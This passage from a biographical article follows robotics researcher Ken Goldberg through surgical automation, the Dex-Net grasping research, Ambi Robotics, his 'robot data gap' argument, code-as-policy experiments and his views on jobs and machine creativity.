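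*STITCH 2.0* (Hari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved on from plastic blocks to sewing up a wound in a soft practice pad, where thread can tangle and the material gives way. The system locates the curved needle with a pair of cameras, plans evenly spaced stitches, and sweeps the thread aside before pulling the needle through. Over 15 trials it averaged 4.87 of the 6 planned stitches and closed 74 percent of the wound, compared with 2.93 stitches and 22 percent for the previous version. When a person could step in up to twice per trial, it completed all six stitches every time. It took 99 seconds per stitch, almost two-thirds of which it spent locating the needle, whereas a surgeon can make a stitch in 5 to 10 seconds.

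In 2024, Goldberg and Gary Guthart, then Intuitive's chief executive, proposed the name "augmented dexterity" for this arrangement, in which the robot performs a subtask while a surgeon watches, ready to take over at any moment. Other researchers have adopted the term, and MACAW and *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) apply it to debridement, the removal of dead or damaged tissue. According to *AGRO-SUVIDE*, most such systems have separate modules for perception, planning and control, with explicit rules for moving from one step to the next. STITCH 2.0 fits this description.

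A group at Johns Hopkins University has done more with less hand-written structure. Its system, SRT-H, learned from demonstrations and uses one network to choose the next step and another to move the instruments. In 2025 it clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders outside the body without human help. This is closer to real surgery than working on a practice pad, but the two groups attempted different tasks and nobody has compared their systems directly.

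### A journal for automation

In 2004 the engineering society IEEE split its journal on robotics and automation in two. Goldberg co-founded one of the successors, *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* (T-ASE), and was the first chair of its advisory board. He thought automation lacked a science of its own. In a talk outline for the Harry Walker speakers' agency, he compares manufacturing automation to computing in the early 1960s, "a patchwork of ad-hoc solutions" without formal models of how parts behave.

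In his editorial *What Is Automation?* (2012), Goldberg distinguished robotics from automation. Robotics research emphasizes intelligence and adaptability, so that machines can cope with surroundings that haven't been arranged for them. Automation research emphasizes efficiency, quality and reliability over long periods, often in places engineers have organized for the machine. His part feeder was automation in this sense, since it used cheap hardware and came with a guarantee. A later editorial was titled *One Robot is Robotics, Ten Robots is Automation* (2016).

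Peter Luh was the journal's first editor-in-chief. Goldberg later held the post from 2012 to 2016 or slightly longer, according to the two editorials, and had left it by the time of Pransky's interview in April 2019. He also sits on the editorial board of *Science Robotics*, which published the augmented dexterity proposal.

In 2012 Goldberg and Ayorkor Korsah, a computer scientist at Ashesi University in Ghana, founded the African Robotics Network to connect teachers, researchers and companies across the continent. Its first competition was for a classroom robot costing about ten dollars. One winner, Tom Tilley, built his for $8.96 from a video game controller, with two lollipops as counterweights. The network won a Disruptive Innovation Award at the Tribeca Film Festival in 2013.

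### Students and collaborators

Dezhen Song finished his doctorate in 2004. He and Goldberg worked on the Tele-Actor and on the related problem of choosing the single view that best satisfies many people who want to point one camera in different directions. Song became a professor at Texas A&M University and later moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

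Sanjay Krishnan and Animesh Garg studied how robots can learn long tasks from demonstrations. In *Transition state clustering* (2017), they and their co-authors looked for moments when the pattern of motion changes in the same way across several demonstrations, such as when a needle enters tissue. These moments divide the task into steps without manual labels. *SWIRL* (2019) then learns a separate goal for each step, which helps when success would otherwise be measured only at the end of the task. Krishnan, who also worked on the earthquake artwork Bloom, joined the faculty of the University of Chicago, and Garg went to the University of Toronto and then Georgia Tech.

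Ichnowski worked on both peg transfer and FogROS2 as a postdoc and now runs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, where Goldberg earned his doctorate. Minho Hwang and Daniel Seita, who co-wrote the peg-transfer paper with him, also became professors, Hwang at the Daegu Gyeongbuk Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea and Seita at USC.

Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning, has been Goldberg's closest faculty collaborator at Berkeley. They worked together on surgical robots, cloud robotics and grasping. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, a company that makes software for warehouse robots, and joined Amazon in 2024 when it hired Covariant's founders.

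Goldberg often credits students with new directions in his work. He told Scallan that, "as usual", it was a student, Max Fu, who drew his attention to recent progress in having language models write robot programs.

### Honours

Goldberg's first major awards supported promising young faculty. The National Science Foundation named him a Young Investigator in 1994, and in 1995 he received a Presidential Faculty Fellowship from the foundation and the White House. The robot industry's trade association gave him its Joseph Engelberger Award in 2000, and the IEEE gave him a Major Educational Innovation Award in 2001.

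The IEEE made him a Fellow in 2005 "for contributions to networked telerobotics and geometric algorithms for automation", a citation that covers both his internet robots and his part-handling work. In 2016 the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave him the George Saridis Leadership Award, which recognizes leadership and service to the field.

The National Academy of Engineering elected Goldberg for his research, teaching and practical work on handling industrial parts with robots, according to CITRIS. The academy announced its new members on February 10, 2026, according to The Stanford Daily's *Three Stanford professors elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2026).

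## Learned grasping, Ambi Robotics and the argument over robot hype, 2015 to 2026

Goldberg's 1993 part feeder needed the exact outline of each part. A factory has that outline, but a robot that picks goods for online orders has to handle objects nobody has measured. It sees them from one side through a noisy camera and has a few seconds to choose a grip. In the mid-2010s, Goldberg and his students began training neural networks to make that choice.

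A network needs many examples of good and bad grasps. Sergey Levine's team had collected over 800,000 by running up to 14 robot arms for more than two months. Jeff Mahler, then Goldberg's doctoral student, and his colleagues generated the examples by computer instead. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset of 6.7 million simulated grasps and the network they trained on it. Dex-Net is short for Dexterity Network.

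### How Dex-Net works

The gripper has two parallel fingers, like the one in the part feeder. The team built and used the dataset in six steps:

1. They took 1,500 digital models of objects, 129 of them laser scans of real ones, and scaled each to fit the gripper. They then worked out the ways each object could rest on a table, using an algorithm from Goldberg's earlier research.
2. They chose up to 100 grasps per object. Each grasp is a pair of points on opposite sides, where the fingers would press toward each other.
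3. They scored each grasp by the size of the push or twist it could resist in its weakest direction. A real robot never knows exactly where an object is, so the computer shifted the object and gripper slightly at random, varied the friction, and averaged the scores. A grasp counted as good if its average passed a threshold and the gripper hit neither the object nor the table. About 21 percent of the examples were good.
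4. They rendered what a depth camera would record, which is the distance to each point in view, and added noise like that of a real sensor. They cropped each image around the grasp and turned it so that the fingers always closed along the same line. This spared the network from having to learn that a rotated grasp is still the same grasp.
5. They trained the network for two days on one graphics card. It estimates Q(u, y) = E[S | u, y], where u is the grasp, y is the depth image, and S is 1 for a good grasp and 0 for a bad one. Q is therefore the probability that the grasp will hold, given what the camera can see.
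6. On the real robot, the software proposes several hundred grasps. The arm carries out the one with the highest Q that it can reach without a collision.

The first test used eight 3D-printed objects with shapes that are hard to hold. After extra training on simulated copies of them, the network succeeded in 93 percent of 80 attempts. An older method, which matches the camera image to a stored model and looks up a grasp, reached 95 percent but took three times as long. On ten unfamiliar household objects, the network succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the older method.

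With a slower search for candidate grasps, the robot succeeded in 94 percent of attempts on 40 other household objects, including a can opener and a washcloth. The paper's figure of 99 percent covers only the 69 grasps in that test that the network rated more likely than not to succeed. Each object also lay alone on a table. Most failures occurred when the camera missed a thin part or the network misjudged whether the fingers would fit into a narrow gap. Later versions of Dex-Net added suction cups and picking from heaps, both of which parcel sorting needs.

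### Ambi Robotics

In 2018 Goldberg's group demonstrated its grasping system to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Goldberg started Ambi Robotics with Mahler, Stephen McKinley, David Gealy and Matt Matl, who had all contributed to Dex-Net. Both he and the company date its founding to 2018. It was first called Ambidextrous Laboratories and announced itself in March 2021, when it also appointed Jim Liefer as chief executive.

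Ambi Robotics' main product is AmbiSort. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one version sorts boxes, flat parcels and plastic bags into mail sacks, and another moves parcels from bulk bins into large containers or onto conveyors.

Goldberg told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that parcels suit robots because they are usually opaque and have flat surfaces. A warehouse can also tolerate a drop rate of about 1 percent. But the robot lifts with up to a dozen suction cups on a bulky head, which has to reach into a bin without hitting other parcels. The cups can slide off if a parcel twists, and the head can hide the barcode. In hot, humid weather boxes swell, and the cups no longer seal against the boxes' curved sides.

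An Ambi machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Loose household goods are much harder for robots to handle. On the podcast Automated in November 2025, Goldberg gave the examples of eyeglasses, which a gripper can damage, and a clear, empty cracker wrapper, which a depth camera may not detect.

Ambi's machines record every pick, at first mainly to help with maintenance. By 2025 they had sorted more than 100 million parcels and, because many ran at once, recorded 22 years of operation in four calendar years. Engineers used 1 percent of these records to train a new model, which Goldberg says picks more accurately than the one trained in simulation. He told Scallan that the original training had not included bags, which deform in ways that are hard to model, but that the system learned to handle them from real examples.

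In February 2026 Ambi Robotics reported totals of 150 million parcels and 250,000 hours, or about 28 years. It also advertised "superhuman performance with over 99.9% uptime". Uptime is the share of time a machine is available to work, not the share of parcels it picks correctly.

The company's newer machine, AmbiStack, packs parcels onto pallets. At its launch, Mahler, the chief technology officer, said it had learned through trial and error in simulation, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Introduces AmbiStack, an AI-Powered Robotic Stacking Solution for Warehouse Operations* (2025). Goldberg says it leaves 30 percent less empty space than a competing system. By May 2026 it was in commercial use, and Ambi Robotics reported a fivefold increase in customer throughput. Both figures come from the company. Ambi has also begun licensing its software to other automation companies.

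Goldberg co-founded Ambi and Jacobi Robotics, which makes motion-planning software for robot arms, and is chief scientist of both. NYU's *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) lists both posts. He has a commercial interest in the debate over how to train robots because he recommends the approach that Ambi uses.

### The robot data gap

According to The Robot Report, Tesla's Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang are among those who expect large datasets to produce capable humanoid robots within a few years. They hope to repeat the success of language models. A vision-language-action model is a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions.

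Goldberg objects that the data does not exist. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, he explains that training such a model requires video paired with the robot's motor commands. The internet has plenty of text and video but almost no motor commands.

Goldberg measures the shortage in time, an idea he credits to Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. That company had collected 10,000 hours of data, slightly over a year's worth, by having people operate robots remotely. A person would need about 1.2 billion hours, or 137,000 years, to take in the training data of a large vision-language model. Goldberg rounds these figures to one year and 100,000 years and calls the difference the "robot data gap".

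His estimate of how much robot data there is has since risen. In his 2026 ICRA talk he put it at a few years, according to Leiphone, but by September he told Scallan it was 10 to 100 years. The later estimate reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to between 1,000 and 10,000. Some of the change may come from what he counts, since Ambi alone had 22 years of data in 2025.

Reading time is a rough way to compare robot data with text. An hour of robot data includes thousands of images and joint positions, far more raw information than an hour of text, although consecutive images are nearly identical. The tasks are also repetitive. Goldberg is one of about 150 co-authors of Open X-Embodiment, a shared dataset covering 160,000 tasks, and he pointed out at ICRA that most of them amount to picking something up and putting it somewhere else.

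No one knows how much data a robot needs, either. Children learn both to talk and to stack blocks in a few years. Goldberg told Automated that his comparison was "somewhat naive" and that he does not expect the problem to take 100,000 years. In 2024 he had suggested that a robot could learn from far fewer examples if motions share a lot of structure, as images do. That structure lets neural networks compress an image to a few hundred bits.

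Supporters of larger datasets can also reply that collection will speed up. Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years assumes the current rate, but 100,000 robots recording around the clock would gather that much data in one year. A robot model can start from a network already trained on internet data, so it doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. Supporters can also cite Rich Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones. Goldberg accepts that this will eventually happen in robotics too, but he disagrees about when and doubts that investors will wait long for robots that can't yet earn money.

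Online video and simulation appear to offer much more data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover the exact motion of fingers and objects from it. Simulation can supply unlimited data, and robots have used it to learn to walk and do backflips. But Goldberg considers it unreliable for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass.

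Dex-Net learned entirely from simulation, but it had to predict only whether a single grip would hold, and its scores already allowed for small errors. Folding laundry involves a long series of changing contacts, and errors can build up.

### Good old-fashioned engineering

Goldberg prefers a fourth source of data, robots that do paid work. Their data is realistic, but customers have to buy the robots first, so the robots must work well before that data exists. To make them work well enough, he proposes combining learned networks with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which means building a robot's software from separate modules based on geometry and physics. Engineers can test, repair and replace these modules one at a time. One example is the Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements into a running estimate of where something is.

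Goldberg cites Ambi and the driverless taxi company Waymo as successful examples. At ICRA he estimated that Tesla had 9 billion miles of driving data, about 50 times as much as Waymo, but said Waymo often did better on measures such as how rarely a person has to take over. He conceded that Waymo's laser sensors might explain this. The companies also operate under different conditions, so the comparison can't show how much the engineering contributed.

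### Code as policy

In late 2025 Goldberg found what he called the "missing link" between the two approaches in the work of his student Letian "Max" Fu. Fu was having language models write programs that control robots, a method known as code as policy. Such a program can call a learned network to find a cup in an image and then use a classical algorithm to plan the arm's path to it. Jacky Liang, a co-author of Dex-Net 2.0, had led early work on this method at Google in 2022, but the language models of that time were much worse at writing code.

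In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. Earlier researchers had often given models ready-made commands for things like stacking objects in order, which made it hard to tell how much the models contributed. The team therefore compared these commands with basic ones, such as finding an object in an image or calculating the joint angles for a position. The models did worse with the basic commands.

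Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the same basic commands. After debugging, their programs succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average, and no model matched this on its first attempt. The models improved when they could read error messages and try again. Adding raw camera images made them worse, but they did better when another model described in words what had changed in the scene. The researchers suspect that models rarely see code and pictures of physical tasks together during training.

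They combined these lessons in a system called CaP-Agent0. It uses the written descriptions and a library of nine functions drawn from the models' own successful programs. At each turn, a model merges nine candidate programs into one. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, but the comparison favored it because it could look at the result and try again, while the human programs ran only once.

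The team also compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on altered versions of standard simulated tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over three groups of tasks.

| What changed | CaP-Agent0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped places | 20% | 25% |
| The instruction named a different object | 16% | under 1% |

Two other vision-language-action models scored zero on everything. These results support Goldberg's claim that such models fail when a task changes slightly. His preferred alternative also needs much improvement, since it failed at least 80% of the time.

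Results on a physical robot were better, though the tasks were simpler. The team trained a small language model in simulation, rewarding it for writing programs that worked. After the training, its programs stacked cubes on a real arm in 76 percent of 25 attempts, up from 12 percent before. A human expert's program succeeded 84 percent of the time.

A competing system has since done better on a mobile robot. In *MobiAgent* (2026), CaP-X reached a radio in all ten attempts but completed the grasping task in only two, while MobiAgent succeeded in nine. CaP-X's failures were in grasping, which Goldberg has worked on for forty years. The sample was small, and the developers were testing their own system against a rival.

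Longer programs pose another difficulty because a model may break one part while fixing another. Goldberg's student Eric Chen suggested dividing the program into a graph of tasks, such as locating an object, moving the arm or grasping, and assigning a separate AI agent to each. Goldberg presented this "graph as policy" at ICRA in 2026. He told Scallan that using agents in this way was "the biggest thing since the internet" for him.

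### Multiplicity, jobs and humanoids

Goldberg has long argued that people should think less about machines replacing them and more about working with machines. According to Robohub, he was promoting this idea at the World Economic Forum in early 2015 as "multiplicity". The name is a response to the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. In *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, Goldberg defines multiplicity as diverse groups of people working with diverse groups of machines to solve difficult problems.

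That October he reviewed three books for *Nature* in *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015), comparing fear of the singularity to the racist panic over Chinese workers in 19th-century America. He applied multiplicity to employment in a 2017 Wall Street Journal essay, which Boing Boing excerpted in *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?* (2017). In the essay, he wrote that most computer scientists considered predictions about robots stealing jobs "greatly exaggerated". A later essay, *Multiplicity*, presents the idea as a remedy for political and social polarization.

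Multiplicity describes a good way to use machines, but it doesn't address the warnings that prompted it. Stephen Hawking and others worried that machines might no longer need human partners. According to 80,000 Hours, Goldberg gives little weight to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, though he did not debate the point in the 2024 interview. He did say there that sustained exponential growth is extremely rare in technology, with computer chips as the great exception, and that nobody can schedule a breakthrough.

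Goldberg bases his view of how robots will affect jobs mainly on demographics. He expects aging populations to cause a shortage of workers, especially in home care. He accepts that automation eliminates some jobs, but says that people who work with Ambi's machines get raises because they sort more parcels, though this evidence comes from his own company. In September 2026 he told Scallan that robots would "shift jobs" toward work that depends on human contact, such as teaching and nursing. But he added that if he needed help getting dressed in old age, he would choose a robot over a stranger.

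Goldberg is certain that general-purpose humanoid robots will arrive eventually. In 2024 he said the missing breakthroughs might take 10, 20 or 30 years. On Automated he offered to bet against humanoids in the home within two years and was unsure they would be there even within ten. He expects robots to master one task at a time, moving from warehouses to factories, then hospitals, then homes. He worries that exaggerated promises will end in disappointment and a collapse in funding, as the dot-com boom did.

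### Machine creativity

Goldberg has changed his mind about whether machines can be creative. He discussed the question in *Ingenious*, a 2015 interview with Nautilus. In 2025 he told Automated that for many years he had seen no evidence of creativity in machines and thought it required people, but that image generators had convinced him he was wrong. He was also impressed when a language model, asked for uses of a guitar pick, suggested a miniature sail for a toy boat. He had once built a website to recommend jokes, and was still waiting for an AI to write a great one.

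In 2024 Goldberg described language models as very good at "interpolation", by which he meant combining patterns from their training data. He counted new poems and stories as interpolation. AI proofs of open problems in mathematics are harder to describe this way. If interpolation means staying close to existing examples, such proofs count against his description, because an open problem has no published solution to copy. If it means combining known techniques in new ways, the proofs may fit, but much of human mathematics does too.
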